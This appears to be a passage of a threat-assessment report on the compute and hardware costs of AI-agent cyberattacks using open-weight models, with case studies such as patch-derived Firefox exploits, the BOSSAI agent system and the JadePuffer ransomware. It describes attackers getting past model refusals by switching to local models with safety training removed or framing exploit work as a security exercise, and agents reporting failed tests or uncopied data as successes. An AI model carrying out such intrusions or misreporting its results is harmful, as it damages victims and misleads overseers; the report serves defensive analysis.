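With 100 million tokens, an agent that summarizes its context at 200,000 tokens and continues from a new prompt of 20,000 gets about 900 turns. Lowering the limit to 100,000 gives it about 1,700. Without summarizing, an agent that starts at 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn would get only about 440 turns, and its last prompt would be almost 450,000 tokens long. A harness may therefore summarize well before the model's limit to save tokens.

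The server has to process the summary as new input because the old cache no longer matches, but this costs only about 13 cents for 20,000 tokens at Opus prices. The greater risk is that the summary leaves out something the agent needs later, such as a password it found 300 turns earlier or a list of approaches that failed. Success rates still rose with larger budgets in AISI and Irregular's experiments with compressed histories, so this loss of detail doesn't generally stop recent closed models from making progress.

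### Do long contexts make an agent worse?

Most of the evidence on this is indirect. AISI reports that until recently many models stopped improving early in a long attempt because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Newer frontier models make better use of large budgets, but losing track of a long plan may still have stopped GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones".

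DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context. But accepting a long prompt, or doing well on such tests, doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the information correctly. When the developer in Peng and colleagues' study used GLM-5.2, 74.9% of the changes to the code were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Opus. GLM more often imported files that didn't exist or called functions in outdated ways. Peng and colleagues point out that both models have a million-token window, so a smaller window can't explain these errors. But the harness and the numerical precision changed along with the model, so the study can't isolate the model's effect.

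Long contexts also slow generation somewhat. In Zhu and colleagues' Codex sessions, the median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with prompts of 12,000 tokens to 55 with prompts of 185,000. Speeds varied widely even between prompts of the same length, so other factors also affected speed.

Some apparent failures to recall long context come from the serving software. Quilici and colleagues describe a test that hid 128 facts in a shared text of 127,500 tokens. The model found only two because the software had copied parts of the cache to the wrong places. After a fix, it found all 128. A speed benchmark wouldn't have revealed the error, and an attacker who self-hosts the model could easily mistake such a fault for a limit of the model.

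## What hardware and hosted inference cost

Most of the calculations so far use a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. That is realistic for an H100 in December 2026, but a B200 usually costs more than twice as much. A customer also has to find a seller with an available machine, which was very hard in early 2026.

### The layers of the rental market

The large clouds charge the most. In October 2026, one H100 in an eight-chip server cost $6.88 an hour at Amazon Web Services (AWS), $10.00 at Oracle, $11.06 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft Azure, according to an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). These are on-demand prices, which require no commitment. Specialist clouds, which the industry calls neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips and are usually cheaper. Lambda, for example, charges $3.99 an hour for the same chip in the same kind of server, according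 to its *AI cloud pricing*.

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai connect customers with private hosts who have idle chips and set their own prices. On October 10, the cheapest single H100 there with fast chip-to-chip links cost about $1.68 an hour, from a host that Vast.ai had not verified. According to Sacra, Runpod rents out machines from both data-center partners and vetted private hosts. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an H100 at $4.39 an hour from the data-center partners and starting at $2.69 from the private hosts.

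The cheapest capacity is interruptible, meaning the provider can take the machine back at any time. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists interruptible H100s from $0.79 an hour, compared with $4.50 on demand, but the interruptible price can change every 15 minutes. An interruption erases the loaded model and the KV cache. The harness stores the agent's history as text, so the run usually loses only the time needed to reload the model and repeat the prefill, and perhaps the step in progress.

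Much of the difference in price comes from how long customers commit to renting. In May, an AWS server with eight B300s cost $142 an hour on demand and $62 an hour on a three-year plan, according to Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* (2026). Large clouds also include more processors, memory and support. Even so, prices vary widely for nominally the same product. On November 5, AIMultiple found H200s offered at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

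The lowest advertised prices are rarely for a machine that can run a large open model. They tend to be for a single chip. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, and GLM-5.3 needs about 390 GB even at 4 bits. Many of the cheap H100s are also the PCIe version, which Runpod rents for $2.89, compared with $4.39 for the SXM version. The PCIe version usually has much slower links to other chips. Slower links hardly matter for a model that fits on one chip, but GLM-5.2 can need 156 exchanges between chips for every token.

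### Prices in late 2026

The table gives prices per chip-hour. The AWS prices are the US rates that took effect in July, from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which covers machines that customers reserve for a fixed period and pay for in advance. The H100 rate rose to $5.97 in October. The last column shows an index of "implied" rental prices for November 28, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

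| Chip | Lambda | Runpod | Nebius | AWS, reserved | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.99 | $4.39 | $4.50 | $5.19 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $5.29 | $5.40 | $5.97–6.87 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.69 | $7.99 | $8.50 | $12.36 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | $8.99 | $9.50 | $14.04 | $10.85 |

The index is hard to interpret because EconoTimes neither names it nor explains how it derives an implied price. It puts the H100 well below every listed price and the H200 above most of them. For the H100, other evidence also suggests that customers pay less than the advertised rate. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals at specialist clouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The completed-rental index gives more weight to big customers, who can negotiate, so someone renting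 one server for a day should expect to pay the advertised price.

Renting a server with eight chips costs about $32 an hour with H100s at Lambda, $42 with H200s at Runpod, $54 with B200s at Lambda and $112 with B300s at AWS.

### How prices moved

H100 rental prices fell for about two years before they rose. The market-wide price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. AWS cut its on-demand price by 44% in June 2025. Many analysts expected H100 prices to keep falling as the faster B200s arrived.

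Demand for AI agents and open models used up the spare GPU capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term B200 prices rose faster, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April (Tunguz, 2026, *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*).

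The composite index did not reflect the shortage. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, although on-demand H100s had been sold out since February. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand machines rarely change their prices, so the first sign of rising demand is a lack of available machines. A steady list price is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could rent the hardware.

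List prices caught up later in the year. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS raised the price of a reserved server with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour early in 2026. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports that AWS raised its reserved prices again in July, by about 20%. That increase brought the same server to $47.76 an hour. A third increase in October added 15% to the US price of an H100. Runpod raised its hourly H100 price from $3.29 in August to $3.99 in October and $4.39 in November.

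The market may be turning again. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers. A week later, brokers told the same outlet that some AI startups were quietly reselling rented computing power they didn't need. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) adds that prices for multi-year rentals are falling. The short-term market showed no clear effect by the end of November, when the implied price of a B200 rose 4.7% in a week and that of a B300 fell 5.7%. Posted prices tend to follow contract prices with a delay, so a small customer might see lower chip rental prices in early 2027 if the surplus lasts.

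### A small buyer with cash but no contract

During the shortage, customers who could pay often still couldn't rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find chips, asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers were sold out. Some of the largest specialist clouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at AWS.

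Anyone who needed a machine only briefly also couldn't benefit from the low contract prices. A one-year contract for eight H100s at $2.35 an hour comes to about $165,000, and providers typically want a quarter of that, about $41,000, upfront. Stocktwits' *Nebius Stock Gets A Double Boost Overnight From Cloud Price Hike Buzz* reports that Nebius raised its on-demand prices by an average of 29% in June, but only for new customers.

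Reserving a machine costs more than renting one when it happens to be available. Lambda rents single servers on a first-come basis at $3.99 an hour per H100. Its reserved clusters cost up to $6.16 an hour per chip and start at 16 chips for two weeks, or about $33,000 at the top rate. AWS sells much smaller reservations, starting at one day. Eight H100s for a day cost about $1,150 at the October price, and eight B200s cost about $2,400 at the July price. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead if AWS still has a slot open.

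During a shortage, someone who needs one server for a day or two mostly faces a higher price and a wait of unknown length. Shortages are a bigger obstacle to attackers who want dozens of servers at once or who have to act before a target patches a flaw. They also push small buyers toward hosted inference, where the provider has already secured the chips and can see what its customers do with them. Hosting providers can run short too. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that companies reselling rented computing power were struggling to get enough of it.

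A surplus has the opposite effect. Every startup that sublets its servers becomes another seller that any identity checks on cloud customers would have to cover.

### Buying the hardware

A cloud provider can't cut off an organization that owns its hardware, but the hardware needed to run large models is expensive. IntuitionLabs cites $25,000 to $40,000 for one H100, so eight cost $200,000 to $320,000, not counting the rest of the server. At Lambda's price of $32 an hour, the same money would rent an eight-chip server around the clock for 9 to 14 months. Buying makes sense only for an organization that expects to use the machine heavily for a year or more, or one that will pay a lot to avoid renting from a cloud provider.

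Individuals can afford hardware that runs small models. Nvidia launched its top gaming card, the 32 GB RTX 5090, at $1,999 in January 2025, and its unified-memory desktop, the DGX Spark, at $3,999 that October. Both prices predate the worst of the memory shortage, so they are best treated as lower bounds for late 2026. Individuals can also rent such machines. Runpod charges $1.39 an hour for an RTX 5090, and the chip used in the DGX Spark typically rents for $0.37 an hour on Vast.ai, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. At 15 to 30 tokens per second, writing 400,000 tokens takes about four to seven hours, which comes to $1.40 to $2.70 at the $0.37 rate, not counting prefill.

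Electricity adds little to the cost of running a model. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a month of constant use takes about 500 kilowatt-hours, or $76 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. IntuitionLabs' comparison of renting and buying one H100 repeats an estimate of $1,000 to $2,000 a month, which is far too high for a single chip. A whole server with eight chips draws around 10 kilowatts, for about $1,100 a month. Power supply and heat are bigger obstacles than the bill, because 10 kilowatts is several times what an ordinary household circuit can deliver, and almost all of it turns into heat.

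Rising memory prices have made every kind of machine more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that in early 2026, contract prices were heading for about five times the previous year's level for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, and about four times for LPDDR5, the low-power type in laptops and unified-memory desktops. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or canceled new installations, which reduced the supply of chips for rent.

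The shortage also makes it more expensive to run a large model without data-center chips by keeping most of it in ordinary memory. This takes hundreds of gigabytes of that memory, the product whose price rose the most. The market researcher TrendForce expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power.

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* reports that by early 2026, buyers of Nvidia's newest workstation cards were waiting three to seven months for delivery. It also cites a Financial Times report that chips under US export restrictions more than doubled in price on China's black market in the first half of the year.

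### What hosted tokens cost

The blended price, which is the total bill divided by the total number of tokens, is useful for comparing hosted inference with a rented server. AISI's estimates for a range run, based on the developers' advertised prices in July, work out to $0.46 per million tokens for GLM-5.2 and $0.012 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Without a discount for cached tokens, GLM-5.2 would cost at least $1.40 per million.

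A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so it becomes the cheaper option only above a certain number of tokens:

break-even tokens per month, in millions = monthly cost of the server ÷ blended price per million tokens

At $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for a month of 720 hours.

| Hosted price per million tokens | Tokens per month to break even | Runs of 100 million tokens |
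|---|---|---|
| $0.012 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 1,450 billion | 14,500 |
| $0.46 (GLM-5.2) | 38 billion | 376 |
| $1.00 (assumed) | 17 billion | 173 |
| $1.40 (GLM-5.2 without a cache discount) | 12 billion | 123 |

For GLM-5.2, the attacker would have to make more than 12 long runs a day. A group attacking many organizations at once could plausibly need that many, but one person working on a single target would need far fewer.

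The server must also be able to process that many tokens. In the AgentX benchmark, the cost of running GLM-5.3 on B200s at 98 tokens per second per agent implies that each chip processes about 31 million tokens an hour. An eight-chip server could then process 247 million tokens an hour, or 178 billion a month. At $24 an hour, it would break even with hosted GLM-5.2 at 21% of its capacity. Self-hosting V4-Pro would not save money at these prices, because even eight of the faster GB300s, fully loaded and at the same $24 an hour, would cost about 1.4 cents per million tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek charges.

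### What idle time does to the answer

With idle time included, the formula for the cost of a token becomes

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ (capacity in millions per hour × share of capacity used)

The next table applies this to GLM-5.3 on eight B200s, first at the assumed $3 per chip and then at Lambda's $6.69. The hosted price for comparison is $0.46, assuming GLM-5.3 costs the same as GLM-5.2.

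| Share of capacity used | At $3 per chip-hour | At $6.69 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.10 | $0.22 |
| 50% | $0.19 | $0.43 |
| 25% | $0.39 | $0.87 |
| 10% | $0.97 | $2.17 |
| 1% | $9.71 | $21.70 |

At Lambda's price, the server has to be 47% busy to match the hosted price, and at AWS's reserved price of $12.36 it has to be 87% busy. AgentX measured fully loaded machines with well-tuned software, so a small operator would probably need to keep its server busier than these percentages.

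A single user can fall far below that. The developer in Peng and colleagues' study used about 1% of the capacity that AgentX's rate implies for four B200s. Reserving those chips for the 28 days would cost about $10,750, while buying the number of tokens the developer used would cost about $420 at GLM-5.2's blended price.

Older chips rent for less but don't solve the problem. In NVIDIA's own figures for GLM-5.3, an H200 generates roughly a quarter to a third as many tokens as a B200. If AgentX's results scale the same way, eight H200s at Runpod's $5.29 would cost $0.54 to $0.66 per million tokens even when fully busy, which is more than the hosted price. Eight H100s at $3 might cost less than the hosted price, but only if they matched the H200's speed, stayed busy two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, and ran the 4-bit version, since the 8-bit one doesn't fit.

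Renting for a whole month isn't necessary, since Runpod bills by the second. Keeping GLM-5.3's 756 GB of files in its storage between sessions costs about $53 a month. Runpod also has a "serverless" service that charges only while the machine is in use, at about a third more per hour ($10.79 for a B200 instead of $7.99). This is cheaper than an ordinary rental if the machine would be in use less than about three-quarters of the time. The service is poorly suited to large models because each new start requires loading hundreds of gigabytes before the model can generate its first token.

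A single attack run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 on hosted GLM-5.2. A lone agent generating 200 tokens per second writes the run's 400,000 output tokens in about 33 minutes. Ordinary waits for tools bring the run to around two hours, and prefill and slower tools might stretch it to six. Lambda's B200 server costs $107 for two hours and $321 for six. With about five agents running at once, AgentX's throughput implies about $43 per run, slightly less than the hosted price.

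Self-hosting a single run therefore costs more than using hosted inference, but only by about $60 to $280. For that money, the attacker gets a copy of the model without safeguards, and no inference provider reads the prompts. An attacker who can set up the software and find an available server is unlikely to give up those advantages to save that amount.

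## What complete attacks have cost in tests and in recorded cases

A run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 on hosted GLM-5.2. A complete attack may need many such runs, and somebody first has to find a method that works. The research group Epoch AI has measured both costs for an open-weight model attacking real software. Evidence on attacks by criminals and spies comes from security companies, police and Anthropic, and it covers the victims in much more detail than the computing costs.

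### Six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each

When developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix usually appears in the public code before users receive the update. The time in between is called the patch gap. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack people who still run the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

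GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For each version, the model had to produce a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to the attacker. It had a few simple tools and the information that was public when the version came out, and it worked without human help after the first instruction. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute at the prices providers charge for hosted tokens.

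If GLM-5.3 costs $0.46 per million tokens, as GLM-5.2 did on AISI's ranges, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens, enough for 22 runs of 100 million tokens each. By AISI's rule of thumb, a task that needs billions of tokens would take a skilled human about a week. If 0.34% of the tokens were output, as in ordinary programming sessions, the agent would write 7.4 million tokens, which takes 41 hours at 50 tokens per second. That fits the 48-hour limit, but a run that succeeded in 12 hours must have used fewer tokens, a faster service or several agents at once.

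For a job of this size, self-hosting no longer costs much more than buying tokens. Renting eight B200s from Lambda costs $54 an hour in total, or about $640 for 12 hours and $2,600 for 48.

Speed matters more here than in most attacks. The six versions came out over 40 days, so each was current for less than a week on average, and a 48-hour run takes almost a third of that time. On hardware a tenth as fast, the same work would take 5 to 20 days, and Mozilla would often have replaced the version before the exploit was ready. The exploit would still work on people who update late, but they are a much smaller group.

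The six successes were not independent, so they may make the model look more reliable across versions than it is. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make later attacks harder.

Anthropic had earlier run a similar test with its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic counted individual patches, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes in an upcoming release and needed only one it could use, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is weaker than GLM-5.3.

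### The cost of a method and the cost of repeating it

Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in token fees on Firefox. The six successful attacks cost about $6,000 of this. The rest went into preliminary tests and experiments, including building a realistic offline environment.

If *D* is the cost of developing a method, *C* the cost of using it once and *n* the number of attacks made with it, then

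average cost per attack = *D*/*n* + *C*

The table uses $94,000 for *D* and $1,000 for *C*.

| Attacks made with the method | Average cost per attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 |
| 6 | $16,700 |
| 26 (half a year of weekly releases) | $4,600 |
| 52 (a year of weekly releases) | $2,800 |
| 94 | $2,000 |

An attacker who carried out one attack per weekly release would need almost two years to bring development down to half the average cost per attack. Few methods last that long without changes. After the October 27 fix, anyone using this method may have to pay for part of the development again.

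The $1,000 covers developing an exploit for one version of Firefox, which can be reused on any number of visitors to the page. An attacker who wants many victims can therefore spread even the development cost across them, while one who wants a particular person's files has to pay all of it for a single target.

A criminal could spend less or more than $94,000 on development. Researchers have to keep their tests away from real users and check their results carefully, which a criminal might not bother to do. But the figure excludes the working time of the seven people on the byline and everything that comes after the exploit, such as getting victims to open the page and making money from their files.

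Development can also fail. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on Google Chrome without a comparable result. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. But an attacker has to pay for failed projects as well as failed runs. Epoch AI's two browser projects together cost about $200,000 and produced one method. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but given their cost, quoting the $1,000 alone would be misleading.

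In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 build an exploit for QuickJS, a program that runs web scripts and is far smaller and simpler than its counterparts in Chrome and Firefox. The successful agent used 50 million tokens in just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. If Epoch AI's $1,000 figure leaves out failed attempts, its cost per success was also higher.

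Once someone has developed a method, others may be able to repeat it without paying to develop it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers using publicly available agent frameworks that contain much of the software a group would once have had to build for itself. One Russian-speaking group in the report found an approach that worked against a company in the AI industry, then tried it with small changes on about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days.

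### BOSSAI and the limits of local models

The best-documented attacker to rely on self-hosted models is the operator of BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents. The security company Acronis found the operator's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and his command history. It published its analysis, *BOSSAI*, in November 2026. Acronis is highly confident that he is one person living in Hualien, Taiwan, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

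The operator used hosted commercial models to build and maintain his infrastructure. Those models and commercial versions of Chinese open models repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, so he fell back on local models with their safety training removed. These were less capable, and his hardware limited their performance further. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists his resources as local graphics chips, rented computing power and a fleet of virtual servers.

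The agents targeted hundreds of organizations in 11 countries and obtained data or access at about ten of them, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. That is a success rate of at most 5%. The losses were still serious and included emergency dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei and data from three Thai universities.

Nine of the 12 agents were active while Acronis was watching, and they needed a lot of supervision. They couldn't send each other messages, so the operator copied reports from one to another by hand. More than half of the serious findings from one of his tools were false, so he had to check at least two for every real one. He had also told the agents not to ask him questions, and one that came across a Honduran military system dropped it as outside its assignment without asking him.

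Better hardware would have let him run a stronger model. Eight H100s, enough for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, would have cost about $9,200 at Lambda's price if used continuously for the 12 days Acronis observed him. But Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that the attacks began in April. Running such a server continuously since then would have cost more than $150,000, and GLM-5.3 didn't exist for the first months. He could have rented the server for only the hardest steps, but he would then have had to do more of the work himself.

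The refusals that pushed him toward local models may not stop other attackers. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any provider, including Z.AI, stopped them. Refusals evidently depend on the model and how the user presents the task.

Taiwan's police give a different number of people involved. Investigators suspect three hackers of using BOSSAI to steal reports of cardiac arrests and selling them to funeral businesses, which could then reach the families before their competitors (張, 2026, *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*). Police also arrested a dealer who allegedly sold radios to the funeral operator for listening to emergency dispatchers (報新聞, 2026, *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押*). A court ordered two of the three suspected hackers detained, and prosecutors released the third on bail. No court has convicted any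 of them.

One person may have run the agents while others handled the business. Radar Digital points out that nothing published so far shows that all three suspects took part in the attacks abroad. In either case, making money from the data took people who could go to the scene and talk to relatives. That contact also led to the scheme's discovery in September, after the funeral operator clashed with a family, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster (詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*).

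### JadePuffer and its small bill

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that it considers the first case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent broke into one server and used it to attack a production database elsewhere. The agent issued more than 600 separate pieces of code, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. After one failed login, it produced a working fix in 31 seconds.

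The extortion was badly done. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is also the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a human was still directing the model and calls that person distinctly unskilled.

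Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration, and Clark doesn't identify the model or where it ran, so the case isn't evidence about open-weight models in particular. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* attributes the attack to a single hacker.

Clark writes that such an attack costs close to nothing if the agent runs on stolen credentials, but he has no direct evidence that this one did. A rough estimate suggests that the tokens would have cost little even if the attacker had paid for them. If each piece of code took one turn, and the harness kept the average prompt at 110,000 tokens by summarizing the history, the 600 turns would use about 66 million tokens. That costs about $30 at GLM-5.2's blended price and $56 at the rate AISI calculated for Claude Opus. Ten times as many turns would cost a few hundred dollars.

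### Campaigns that ran on Claude

Anthropic has published details of several campaigns that used its closed Claude models. These details show how many people such operations need and what those people still do, but not what the same attackers could have achieved with an open model. The table uses Anthropic's names and covers one campaign from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and five from the company's September 2026 report.

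| Campaign | Operators | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | about 30 targets, a handful of them breached |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | more than 20 organizations targeted, mail stolen from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | data from about 200 organizations through one breached software provider |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | about 50 organizations targeted, at least three breached |
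| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029 | one French-speaking activist | 42 targets tracked, internal access to at least 14 |

In one GTG-50014 case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login data from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. GTG-10007's agents kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away and reported more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

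Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They also had to deal with false reports, because the passwords Claude reported obtaining sometimes didn't work. The division of labor was similar in 2026, when people picked the victims, reviewed what the agents collected and decided how to profit from it. In several of the most damaging operations, a human directed every step, so more autonomy didn't always mean more harm.

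The attackers were more likely to lose access to the model than to run out of tokens. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. None of the 2026 intrusions used its most capable models, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Some attackers had no accounts of their own to lose, such as the activist behind GTG-50029, who worked for a month entirely on credentials stolen from Anthropic's customers.

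### Was computing power ever the limit?

There is little sign that cost limited the Claude campaigns. One run of 100 million tokens against each of the activist's 42 targets would have cost about $3,600 at AISI's rate for Opus, or $1,900 with GLM-5.2. Ten runs per target would have cost about $36,000 with Opus or $19,000 with GLM-5.2. Stolen credentials could save one person a lot of money in a large campaign, but a smaller one would have been affordable without them.

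Computing power limited BOSSAI mainly by determining which model the operator could use. He could keep agents running for days, but they were not capable enough to accomplish much in that time. Walton told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing resources. Other cases fit this pattern. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), an investigation by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign in Asia that relied on commercial models. Hunt.io had earlier found another operator combining Claude Code with DeepSeek.

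The recorded attacks did not need unusual speed either. In December 2026 Microsoft described an AI-assisted intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker took over three servers in 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). An agent writing 50 tokens per second would complete about 74 turns in that time, if its turns were as long as those in programming sessions. Longer campaigns allow far more time. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who ran 66 operations in 16 days, or about four a day, and reached 48 systems.

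For most of these attackers, their own time was probably worth more than the tokens they used. At an assumed $25 an hour, JadePuffer's estimated bill equals one or two hours of work. If the BOSSAI operator spent eight hours a day copying reports and checking false findings, 12 days of that work would be worth $2,400. Better agents would reduce that labor, and this may help such an attacker more than cheaper tokens would.

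The recorded cases are mostly attacks on easy targets. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, neglected servers and other familiar weaknesses. The Firefox exploits cost roughly 20 to 30 times as much as the estimate for JadePuffer, before any development. Attackers who can't afford that may never try, and the records would not show it. The cases therefore show that computing power is cheap enough for ordinary intrusions, but they are much weaker evidence on whether its cost keeps people from attempting difficult ones.

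### How far the reports can be trusted

Acronis and Sysdig sell protection against the attacks they describe. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits when readers believe that it is capable and that its safeguards work. These interests are a reason to trust the details that are awkward for each company more than its main claims. For instance, Acronis had no commercial reason to dwell on how often BOSSAI's agents failed.

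The companies also saw different parts of the attacks. Acronis could read the operator's files, so its account of his methods and mistakes is fairly strong, but it was less reliable about who else was involved, as the arrests showed. Sysdig observed the first server in the JadePuffer attack and learned about the second mainly from the code it captured there. Anthropic can read what its customers ask Claude to do, in logs that outsiders can't check, but it often has to infer what happened on the victims' networks.

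Much of the evidence comes from the agents' own output, and investigators who rely on it will overcount successes. BOSSAI's agents recorded failed tests as successes. JadePuffer's agent noted that it had copied the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of copying.

Some retellings also go further than the original accounts. The Hacker News noticed that Acronis' summary mentions stolen medical data, while Acronis' detailed account describes the Taipei patient records only as exposed. Lagonsin's article lists those records as stolen. Axios writes that JadePuffer's agents negotiated with the victim, but Clark's account mentions only a ransom note and no negotiation.

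Independent confirmation is rare, but police work supports the core of the BOSSAI case. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a separate attack in July 2026, in which nearly autonomous agents compromised 85 government accounts in about four days. The researchers who investigated that attack suspect the operator was from mainland China, partly because his notes were in simplified Chinese (TechRadar).

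The published cases are not a fair sample of AI-run attacks. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable ones, and its broader study of 832 banned accounts (Anthropic) covers only people who used Claude and were caught. Acronis and VULONE could study their operators closely because both operators had left a server exposed. Attackers who self-host an open model and secure the server are the hardest to count, because they leave no prompts with a provider and no files for researchers to find. BOSSAI's operator self-hosted a model but did not secure the server, and so is probably a poor guide to how well these attackers do.

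## What attackers can spend and what they steal

One 100-million-token run a day on hosted GLM-5.2 costs about $1,400 a month. Renting a server with eight B200s costs about $38,500 a month at Lambda's price. Almost any criminal could afford the hosted runs. Whether an attacker can rent the server depends on how much they earn, how much of it they can spend, and who will accept their money.

### What ransomware earns

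The best public data on criminal income concern ransomware, because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency and the payments are visible on a public blockchain. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a report by the blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis, counts more than $820 million in payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. Ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims than in 2024, but only about 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share ever.

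The $820 million is a lower bound. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million as it traced more payments. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that blockchain analysts report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss a lot.

The number of ransomware victims has kept rising in 2026. The security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 in the third quarter, while more groups were active and fewer victims paid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

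Estimates of a typical payment differ by more than a factor of ten. Chainalysis includes every payment it can trace. Coveware and GuidePoint negotiate with ransomware groups for victims. Coveware's figures appear in its own *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and in Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, and GuidePoint's appear in Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of organizations.

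| Source | Period | Average payment | Median payment | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025 | – | $59,556 | 28% |
| Veeam | late 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 | 20% |
| Coveware | spring 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | – |
| GuidePoint | summer 2026 | $321,000 | – | 21% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | – | $769,000 | – |

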